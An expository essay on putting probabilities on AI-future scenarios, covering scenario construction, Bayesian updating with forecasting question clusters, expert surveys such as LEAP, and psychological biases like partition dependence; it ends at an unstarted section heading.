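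The drawback of publishing scenarios without probabilities became clearer later. Legal Planet's *Scenarios and uncertainty* (2022) describes the newer scenario sets that the IPCC's reports adopted, one for greenhouse gas concentrations and another for the development of societies. The highest concentration scenario, RCP8.5, had no probability attached, and many researchers studying climate impacts called it "business as usual". In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because reaching RCP8.5 would take about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues answered in August that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 to within 1%. Both claims can be true, because Schwalm's concerns emissions so far and Hausfather and Peters's concerns the end of the century. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of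 such high emissions as low, the kind of judgment its scenario team had refused to make in 2000.

This history also gives the planners some support. In 2008, when emissions were growing very fast, some economists argued that even the most pessimistic scenarios might be too low. By 2020, expert opinion about the top of the range had reversed, so a probability fixed in 2008 would have misled people. But forecasters can revise a published probability when coal use slows. Without one, people judged likelihood from a label that nobody had approved.

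### AI scenarios without weights

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, has made the fullest case for scenario planning about AI. It argues that nobody can predict AI reliably, because experts' answers in a large survey changed with the wording of the questions, forecasters in a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, and there is no class of similar past events from which to take a base rate. It therefore recommends testing strategies against several futures. But it concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that "we will have to decide which subset of scenarios is more likely", which is the forecasters' main point. The remaining disagreement is about whether scenarios or forecasts should come first, since Convergence Analysis wants scenarios partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

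The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each scenario, and the decisions that lead to it, seriously. It started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents will speed up AI research at least threefold. It removed the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. The published set ranges from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, with five scenarios and two endings for each.

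The process still involved likelihood in two places. Discarding a combination as implausible means giving it a probability close to zero, and the published summary, *The future of AI*, states that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows. The team said it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are improbable. A reader who sees only the finished set could easily conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster. One sentence giving the omitted futures a probability would have prevented this misreading.

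Metaculus tried combining scenarios with forecasts in its AI Pathways workshop, which it ran with the Future of Life Institute in spring 2023. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030. In the first, society has chosen to hold AI near the level of GPT-4. In the second, an international body runs a single superintelligent system for the public good. In the third, humans slowly lose control of a world of competing AI systems, and in the fourth they are extinct. Experts listed developments that would push the world toward each scenario, and about twenty participants then forecast questions based on those lists, with five or six people answering each question. The Foresight Institute later used the name AI Pathways for a separate pair of scenarios for 2035, also with forecasting questions on the milestones.

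Readers can do calculations with the probabilities that they couldn't do with the stories alone. Participants put the chance that AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting their own supporting software at 90% without a law restricting how such agents can call on AI models, and at 67% with one. They gave such a law a 7% chance by 2027. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a campaign that raised that to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by only 2.3 points. Readers can also check the forecasts against one another. The group gave limits on computing power for AI training a 15% chance by 2027. It gave limits by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and a 10% chance if not. A moderate catastrophe meant one serious enough to alarm a senior leader of a major power. These forecasts are consistent only if the chance of such a catastrophe by 2025 was no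 more than 25%.

But the workshop never assigned probabilities to the four scenarios themselves, and it didn't estimate how much a "yes" to any question should shift a reader's belief from one scenario toward another. Readers therefore can't tell from the forecasts which scenario to expect.

### Clusters of short-range questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose a compromise because they think scenarios show too much of the future to act on and single forecasts show too little. Analysts first write scenarios for the distant future. For each scenario, they then derive a cluster of questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would be early signs of it. Good forecasters put probabilities on those questions and keep revising them.

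Every question has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that a person who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. The questions in a cluster should also differ from one another, so that no single misleading sign dominates. Scoblic and Tetlock also see an advantage over the lists of warning signs that intelligence agencies keep, because a forecast probability can change long before the event, and officials can respond to a rise from 10% to 20%.

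Their own example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Signs of a triumphant China would include control of a disputed island by the end of 2020, economic growth above 10% in 2023, and a Chinese television network overtaking Voice of America among African viewers. The growth question shows how hard it is to write good questions. Official growth in 2023 was about 5%, but 10% would have been surprising even for a triumphant China, so the "no" gave analysts very little information.

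### A cluster for the five AI scenarios

Suppose the five-scenario table from the first section runs to the end of 2031, and forecaster A wants evidence by the end of 2027 about which scenario is unfolding. A could ask whether METR, the evaluation group, will publish a central estimate by 31 December 2027 that Anthropic is progressing at three or more times its historical rate. This is a better question than "Will AI progress speed up dramatically?", which is too vague to pass the clairvoyance test. A then estimates the chance of a "yes" in each scenario. If the answer turns out to be yes, A multiplies each of these chances by the scenario's probability and divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the revised distribution.

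| Scenario | A now | Chance of "yes" in this scenario | A after "yes" | A after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Slow | 20% | 3% | 2.9% | 24.5% |
| Steady | 35% | 10% | 16.7% | 39.8% |
| Fast | 25% | 35% | 41.8% | 20.6% |
| Explosive | 10% | 80% | 38.2% | 2.5% |

Overall, A gives "yes" a probability of 21%. A "yes" would nearly quadruple A's probability of explosive progress, and a "no" would cut it to a quarter of its current value. A second question for the cluster could cover the other end of the scale by asking whether Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will report lower data-centre revenue for the year to January 2028 than for the year before. If A puts the chance of a fall at 50% in a stall, 25% if progress is slow, and 8%, 3% and 2% in the other three scenarios, a fall would raise A's probability of a stall from 10% to 36%. Asking whether OpenAI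 will release a new flagship model in 2027 would be useless, because the answer is almost certainly "yes" in all five scenarios.

The distribution can shift before either question resolves. If good forecasters raise their probability of the METR "yes" from 21% to 50%, A's probability of explosive progress becomes the average of 38.2% and 2.5%, about 20%. This assumes that the news behind the change bears on the scenarios only through METR's estimate.

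A planner who refuses to give the scenarios any starting probabilities can still use the third column. There, a "yes" is eight times as likely under explosive progress as under steady progress, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of explosive over steady progress by eight, whatever they were before. But the column's figures are themselves judgments, and nobody can check them against a record. The planner also can't multiply the effects of the two questions together, because a slump in chip sales would itself make a high METR estimate less likely.

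Question clusters don't help distinguish scenarios that stay alike until late. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the committee's vote, so no question that resolves before the vote can favour one over the other.

### Which decisions need the numbers

Morgan suggests starting with the decision and asking whether a different prediction would change it. If not, no prediction is needed. For example, a ministry that wants to know whether it could reach the heads of the main AI companies in an emergency should test this with an exercise and fix whatever fails. The exercise costs little and is useful in all five scenarios. Scenarios without probabilities are enough for this kind of work, which also includes training staff and looking for gaps in the law.

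Other decisions depend only on whether a probability is above a threshold. The £7 million preparations pay for themselves if the probability of explosive progress is above 7%, so the ministry doesn't have to settle whether it is 12% or 25%. Lempert and colleagues' method leaves this kind of threshold question until last, and A and B can then focus their argument on whether the probability is above 7%.

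If the ministry can delay, the cluster is worth money. By A's figures, buying the preparations now gains £3 million on average. Waiting for METR's answer and buying only if it is "yes" gains £6.5 million on average (a 21% chance of gaining £31.2 million), provided late preparations work as well as early ones. If preparations begun in 2028 would save only £50 million, waiting gains about £2.5 million on average and the ministry should buy now. Morgan recommends staged choices like this when nobody can make a precise enough prediction.

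If a ministry has £50 million to divide between retraining workers, who will need it most if progress is fast, and supporting regions that have invested heavily in data centres, which will need it most if progress stalls, the right split depends on how likely each scenario is relative to the others and how much good the money would do in each. A probability threshold alone can't settle it.

The hardest cases are decisions that nobody can make in stages or hedge, such as whether to allow a training run that might produce a system its makers can't control. Lempert and colleagues' reasoning supports using probabilities here because little hedging is possible, but the deep uncertainty they describe also makes those probabilities least trustworthy. A regulator who declines to name a number still has to allow or forbid the run, and either choice implies a judgment about whether the danger is above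 some level.

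## Dividing AI futures into categories that can be judged

Anyone who puts probabilities on AI scenarios first has to decide which futures belong to each one. In a well-built set, a judge can place any future in exactly one scenario.

### Building a scenario set

The designer of a set of scenarios starts by choosing dimensions, the features of the future that distinguish one scenario from another. A dimension belongs in the set only if a change in it would lead someone to act differently. For a ministry planning for AI, the pace of progress and who builds the first superhuman AI researcher both qualify, but the name of the product does not.

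The designer then divides each dimension into values. Forecasters A and B have already divided the pace of progress into five bands but have not yet set the boundaries. Suppose they agree to measure pace by METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, averaged up to the end of 2031 and divided by the average for 2023–2025.

| Scenario | Pace as a multiple of the 2023–2025 average |
|---|---|
| Stall | below 0.25 |
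| Slow | 0.25 to just under 0.75 |
| Steady | 0.75 to just under 1.5 |
| Fast | 1.5 to just under 4 |
| Explosive | 4 or more |

The choice of baseline matters as much as the boundaries between categories. If Anthropic's pace stayed until 2031 at METR's autumn 2026 estimate of twice the historical rate, it would count as fast in this table. With 2026 as the baseline, the same future would count as steady. A and B could therefore expect the same future and appear to disagree only because they used different baselines.

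Next the designer combines the dimensions and removes the impossible combinations. The second dimension could be who builds the first superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2031 (an American company, a Chinese company, some other organization, or nobody), and the third could be whether the public can use that system by then. Five bands, four builders and two answers make 40 combinations. Five of these are impossible because the public can't use a system that nobody has built, which leaves 35. The designer keeps combinations that are unlikely but possible, such as an American company building a superhuman AI researcher during a stall, since the company could already be close to building one today.

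Few people would give 35 probabilities, so the designer might name the six combinations that matter most and put the other 29 in a residual category. Forecasters give this category its own probability, and if they put it at 40%, the named combinations probably leave out something important.

Finally, the designer writes the resolution rules, which state who decides the outcome, from what source, by what date, and what happens if the source disappears. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. It describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts. One question concerned the best score any AI would achieve on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI's published results determine the answer. If Epoch AI has changed the problems, the institute will pay for a test on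 the original ones, and if that is impossible, it will consult at least three outside experts.

The designer can catch most mistakes by looking for a future that fits two categories (an overlap), a future that fits none (a gap), and a category that depends on several claims, some of which could come true without the others (a bundle).

### Nearly ten million combinations

Ten dimensions with five values each produce 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Judging each one for one second would take a forecaster 113 days without a break. Designers have three main ways to make the number manageable.

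One way to divide AI futures is with a tree of conditional questions, in which each answer determines the next question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2031. If it does, the forecaster gives a 40% chance that a government restricts its release. If it doesn't, the forecaster gives a 25% chance that Nvidia's data-centre revenue is lower in 2031 than in 2026. The tree ends in four outcomes, with probabilities of 24%, 36%, 10% and 30%. These cover every possibility without overlapping, but the tree contains nothing about Nvidia's revenue in a world that has superhuman AI researchers.

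A tree that includes every question on every branch saves no work, because ten dimensions with five options each still produce 9,765,625 endings. Forecasters can reduce the work by assuming that most answers depend on only a few others. If each dimension after the first depends directly on just one earlier dimension, the forecaster needs 4 probabilities for the first and 5 × 4 = 20 for each of the other nine, or 184 in all. (The fifth probability in each group follows from the other four.) Estimating them would take a long afternoon, and the accuracy of the result depends on whether the assumed dependencies are right.

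The designer can also cluster futures by describing a few typical ones and assigning every other future to the one it most resembles. Clusters are easy to explain to a minister or a survey respondent, but their boundaries are vague, and somebody has to judge which description is closest.

The remaining option is to reduce everything to one ordered scale, as A and B did. A single cut on that scale is enough for a forecast. METR (2025) reported a survey on whether growth in effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as more chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. The two categories do not overlap or leave a gap, but the expert's other 80% is not divided any further, and each extra cut would require one more probability.

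### Slow, moderate and rapid

The first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, used clusters. It gave experts three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | years of research take days, weeks or months |
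| Freelance software jobs | about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | nearly all that take up to five days | no human freelancer does better |
| Novels | need heavy human rewriting | publishable after ordinary editing | good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | none can drive itself everywhere | robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can leave the road |
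| Household robots | load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | do it in any American home as fast as most people | work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The descriptions cover capabilities, whether or not anyone has adopted them. A capability counts only if it costs no more than paying a human professional for the same time and is about as reliable as that professional.

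Read literally, the three scenarios leave large gaps. Five areas with three levels each give 243 possible combinations, and only three of these match a scenario in every area. A world with Pulitzer-quality novels and clumsy robots, for example, fits none of them. Murphy and colleagues dealt with this by changing the rule for judging. In December 2030 they plan to ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" Each panellist will pick one, so any future can be classified.

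The rule makes the categories exclusive and exhaustive for each voter, although the texts are neither. It also leaves voters to decide borderline cases. One panellist might give most weight to the robots and another to the novels, so they could vote differently while agreeing on every fact about the world. In the 2025 survey, experts on average expected 28% of panellists to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid. These percentages are predicted vote shares, not probabilities.

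In November 2025 the critic Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slowest scenario was ambitious. It includes robots that load dishwashers, songs as good as a major label's, and software that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Respondents who expected AI to stay roughly where it was had no option matching that view and could not choose "none of these". Murphy and colleagues had summarized the slow scenario as one in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", a poor match for the text respondents saw.

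Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that "best matching" includes futures slower than the slow scenario and futures faster than the rapid one. Murphy added that a fuller set of scenarios would lengthen the survey, and that tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities. Other questions in the survey covered the extremes, and some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

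Listing all 243 combinations would be too long, but a fourth option, "less progress than in the slow scenario", would add only one line and one number. Without it, a forecaster like A, who gives 10% to a stall and 20% to slow progress, has to combine them into 30%, and readers can't recover the separate numbers.

Since that exchange, the slow scenario's claim that AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems has become out of date in mathematics, a possibility few people were discussing. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. The claim is therefore out of date four years before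 the panel votes, whatever happens with household robots. Bouchard was right that the set needed a floor, but a single floor for all five areas would have been too high for robots and too low for mathematics.

Asking about each area separately would avoid the problem. Five areas with four levels each, including a floor, need 15 probabilities, because the last level in each area follows from the others. The answers wouldn't show which advances the forecaster expects to arrive together, but each would cover only one area.

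### The Technological Richter Scale

The same LEAP survey also used a single scale for AI's net impact by the end of 2040, and experts gave a probability to each level from 5 to 10. The forecaster Nate Silver proposed this Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* to rank inventions by their effect on society. Its levels are spaced roughly logarithmically, like those of the earthquake scale. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

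| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7: technology of the month, year or decade | a leading windscreen wiper, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 10: epoch-defining event | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts give level 8 the highest probability, but only 35%, and they think AI is just as likely to reach level 9 or 10. Level 8 is also the median. Most of the 30% on lower levels must be on level 7, because the average level among experts who answered both surveys was 8.06, and it would be lower if much of the probability were on the levels for minor inventions such as windscreen wipers.

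Those experts had averaged 7.86 in 2025. The superforecasters' average changed more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts' probability for level 9 or above rose from 32% in the first survey to 35%. The share of returning experts who rated level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and among superforecasters level 8 replaced level 7 as the most common first choice. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

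An average level is hard to interpret because the scale is logarithmic. If each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' average impact corresponds to about level 9.1, not 8.06, and four-fifths of that impact comes from the 11% probability on level 10. If each level represents only twice the impact, their average impact corresponds to about level 8.5. Silver's scale doesn't specify the factor, so the probabilities for each level are safer to quote than the average.

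The levels do not overlap on paper, and a technology as widely used as AI is very unlikely to fall below level 5. But each level groups futures that have only the size of their impact in common. Human extinction and the end of all disease could both count as level 10, and a government would prepare for them very differently. The levels also have no measurable boundaries. Electricity is on level 8 and the Industrial Revolution on level 9, though much of industry came to run on electricity. Murphy and colleagues accept that the question is too subjective to resolve and say they will never resolve it. They gave $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of scoring the answers. The distribution is therefore a good record of what experts feel about AI's importance, but nobody will be able to judge in 2040 whether one expert's 11% was better than another's 3%.

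### Scenarios as conditions

A set of scenarios can also help people forecast other outcomes, such as AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues used essentially the same three scenarios as LEAP in a survey on these effects, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

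| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Median forecast of annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The economists disagreed widely about the pace of AI. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. Superforecasters were more doubtful about fast progress, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%.

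The economists expected larger effects further out. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, against 2.5% overall. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and to 59.2% in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scenarios, around 10 million jobs, to AI, though they note that the scenarios would probably differ in other ways too.

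A mixture formula connects the conditional forecasts to the overall one. If f(y) is the probability density of growth rate y, then

f(y) = p(slow) × f(y given slow) + p(moderate) × f(y given moderate) + p(rapid) × f(y given rapid).

Averages combine in the same way. Using the medians in the table as rough averages gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or 2.47%, close to the 2.5% the economists gave directly. If they raised the probability of rapid progress to 50% and shrank the other two in proportion, the result would be only 2.8%, so the scenario probabilities make little difference to growth before 2030.

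The formula can also be used to solve for a missing scenario. Respondents gave a range, the 10th to 90th percentile, only for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each range and solved for the combined "slow or moderate" scenario. If an economist gives a narrow range overall but a high probability to a rapid scenario with a wide range, the combined scenario can come out with a negative variance, which is impossible. This happened with 11–21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, and Karger and colleagues excluded those answers.

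They could then work out how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. The variance of the pooled forecast has two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance of the scenarios' averages.

Growth has a standard deviation of 1.98 percentage points under rapid progress and 1.36 in the combined scenario, so the variance within scenarios is 0.14 × 1.98² + 0.86 × 1.36², or 2.14. Average growth is 3.3% under rapid progress and about 2.33% in the combined scenario, a gap of 0.97 points, so the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97², or 0.11. That is 5% of the total variance, close to the 5.1% that Karger and colleagues calculate. An economist who learned today which of the two scenarios would happen would still face about 95% of the variance.

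They split each part again, into each economist's own uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts for 2025–2029 | Share |
|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

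Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI, and far less about how soon AI will become capable. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides the choice that most divided the economists, and any effect of that choice on growth counts as variance within a scenario. But restoring the split doesn't change the conclusion much. With three scenarios and the medians above, the share of variance between scenarios rises from 5% to about 8.5%.

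Bundling is a more serious difficulty. Two economists who both imagine "rapid progress" may have different worlds in mind, and the analysis would treat this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept the point but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots. This makes the respondents more consistent with one another, but it also means that many of them were forecasting for a different scenario from the one described.

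The rapid scenario has no upper limit either, so one economist can picture AI that only just qualifies while another pictures AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the distributions, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap is a reasonable statistical precaution, but it most affects people who expect explosive growth.

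The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions for forecasting other risks. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Both scenarios also include household robots, which have little to do with online fraud.

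The same survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Calculating an overall probability also requires a figure for moderate progress, the scenario the economists thought most likely, but the published summary leaves it out. If that figure is between 1% and 5%, the economists' scenario probabilities give an overall chance between 1.6% and 3.5%.

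## How the list of scenarios changes the probabilities people give

A forecaster can give the same outcome different probabilities on two lists that cover the same futures equally well. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, causes of death and the weather. They have found that people tend to give an outcome a higher probability when it is listed separately than when it is included in a broader category.

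### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that won't start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of participants saw the whole tree and estimated how many failures in 100 each branch accounted for. Another group saw a tree without three of the named branches, so failures of those kinds belonged under "all other problems".

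| Branch | All seven branches shown | Three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | (removed) |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | (removed) |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | (removed) |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

Going by the first group's answers, the second group should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. They answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist. The four remaining branches totalled 61.1% on the full tree, and scaling that up to 100% gives 43.2% for the battery and 12.8% for all other problems. With the other three branches removed instead, "all other problems" got 22.7% when it should have got 61.1%. Experienced mechanics did better, but they too raised this category only about half as much as they should have.

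Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations. Participants might trust the tree to be nearly complete, be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, or fail to think of causes they haven't been shown. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the categories sometimes made it worse.

When a scenario set has a residual category, a high probability for that category is a sign that the list has gaps. But a low one, such as 5%, is little evidence that the list is complete, because people would probably give a low figure even if the list were badly incomplete.

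### Unpacking an event

Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that a branch gained importance when they presented it as two branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory around effects of this kind. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A is

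P(A rather than not-A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not-A)).

The theory's main claim is that a description has more support when it spells out its parts. In one experiment, some participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and their average was 58%. Others estimated the parts separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the average estimate was 32% for the whole, while the estimates for the parts added up to 53%.

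Unpacking can lower the judged probability of an event A as well as raise it, because spelling out the alternatives to A increases the support for not-A. A questionnaire that lists chip shortages, lawsuits, public opposition and exhausted training data as reasons AI progress might slow will therefore tend to lower the probabilities people give for explosive progress, while one that lists routes to explosive progress will tend to raise them.

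The excess over 100% arises when people judge three or more possibilities separately. With only two, an event and its opposite, the answers usually add up to about 100%. The excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies (how many deaths out of 100) than when they estimate the probability of one case. Asking for frequencies also made the conjunction fallacy less common.

Some researchers have reported the opposite effect, which they call the Unlikelihood Effect. In their experiments, people who learned the probability of every pathway to an outcome judged the outcome less likely, apparently because each pathway's probability was low. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original data and found that the result was due in substantial part to a small subset of participants who gave extremely low answers. The experimenters also supplied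 the probabilities of the pathways, whereas participants in Tversky and Koehler's experiments estimated the probabilities of the parts themselves. A designer who shows forecasters someone else's figures for each route to a catastrophe could therefore lower some of their estimates of its overall probability.

### The pull toward equal shares

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased toward an equal share for each category on the list, so the answers changed when the categories did. Fox and Clemen call this effect partition dependence. They suspect that people start by giving each of n categories a probability of 1/n, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. Training did not eliminate it, since leading experts in decision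 analysis showed it too.

A simple formula expresses the idea. If a category deserves probability e on the evidence, the forecaster reports

p = w × e + (1 − w) × 1/n,

where w is the weight on the evidence and 1 − w is the weight on equal shares. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, present a model of this linear form and report experiments that support it.

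The value of n depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities, and wording alone can change that division. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two outcomes, yes and no, and an equal share of 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes and an equal share of 1/7. The first group gave higher probabilities.

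The original studies were small, with between 42 and 144 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. The last column of the table shows the weight on equal shares at which the formula reproduces the result. It is calculated from Ding and Feldman's averages by dividing the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between the two equal shares.

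| Event | Average answer, two-outcome wording | Average answer, many-outcome wording | Equal share under the second wording | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the week's hottest day | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% | 8% |
| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% | 4% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% | 47% |
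| A well-recommended applicant is among the 10 in 100 who get an offer | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% | 31% |

The effects were uneven and smaller than the original ones. The IBM question showed no reliable difference, and the lacrosse question showed one on only one of two statistical tests. A bet also failed to replicate. In 2003, 23% of people took a gamble on a stock under the first wording and 11% under the second, but in the new sample the figures were 21% and 24%. The weekday question is the most persuasive of the five because its two-outcome wording has the lower equal share, and people's answers were lower under that wording too. The implied weights average about 21%. They probably understate the pull toward an equal share, since some people in each group will have ignored the wording and divided the possibilities in their own way.

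The error also appears in prediction markets, where people have money at stake and the price of a contract can serve as a probability. In a study summarized by The Journalist's Resource, Colin Camerer, Ulrich Sonnemann, Thomas Langer and Craig Fox (2013) found it in a laboratory market and in an experiment on basketball and football results that ran for several weeks. Prices from real markets in economic statistics and horse races were consistent with it too. Letting forecasters answer with a range does not remove the error. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also shifted with the number of categories.

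### Experts who imagined too many futures

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later ran the tournaments that identified superforecasters, found the same kind of inflation among professionals. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that lasted almost twenty years. According to Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought. Those he called hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand ideas and more readily see the case for outcomes they don't expect. The foxes forecast better, and when an outcome surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

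Scenario exercises reversed the foxes' advantage over hedgehogs. Tetlock asked experts about the futures of Canada, including Quebec's possible secession, and Japan. They assigned probabilities to broad outcomes, then to more specific stories about how each could come about. The more stories they considered, the more probability they assigned, until the total was well over 100%. Foxes inflated their totals more than hedgehogs did. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that conflicted with their big idea, but foxes found something plausible in each story and gave it some probability without taking the same amount away from the others. In later forecasting tournaments, brief training in scenario methods improved accuracy, though less than training in probability.

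When participants in an AI workshop discuss vivid scenarios before giving probabilities, the most open-minded among them may be the ones whose probabilities most need checking.

### Weak rivals and the favourite

On some measures, adding an implausible option to a list can make the favourite seem more likely, although the pull toward equal shares suggests it should take a little probability from the favourite. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, gave 44 students ten questions about surveys, such as which food American children most often name as their favourite dinner. For the dinner question, some versions listed two plausible answers, pizza and hamburger, and others added two implausible ones, aubergine parmesan and grilled fish. On an 11-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", the students rated the plausible answer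 at 8.55 on average without the implausible options and 9.37 with them. The rating rose for nine of the ten questions.

Paul Windschitl and John Chambers think that people compare the favourite with its rivals one at a time, so adding two weak rivals makes it look stronger. In their raffle experiments, people felt better about holding 39 tickets when three others held 31, 2 and 3 than when a single opponent held 31, although their chance of winning was lower (52% rather than 56%). The effect disappeared when the small rivals held 4 and 8 tickets.

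How likely an outcome feels also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives. Windschitl and Young (2001), in *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty*, studied raffles in which a person held 17 tickets and five others held 42 between them. People felt more certain of winning when the five held 8 or 9 each than when one of them held 16, though the chance of winning was 29% in both cases. People appear to give more weight to the comparison with their strongest rival than to the total held by all rivals.

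However, the effect of weak options did not reliably appear when Windschitl and Chambers asked for numerical probabilities. Windschitl and Krizan (2005), in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, found that verbal scales and time pressure made people rely more on the one-at-a-time comparison. So a far-fetched sixth scenario probably wouldn't raise A's 35% for steady progress by much, but it might change A's answer if a minister asked in conversation how confident A felt about steady progress.

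### Percentages and "1 in X"

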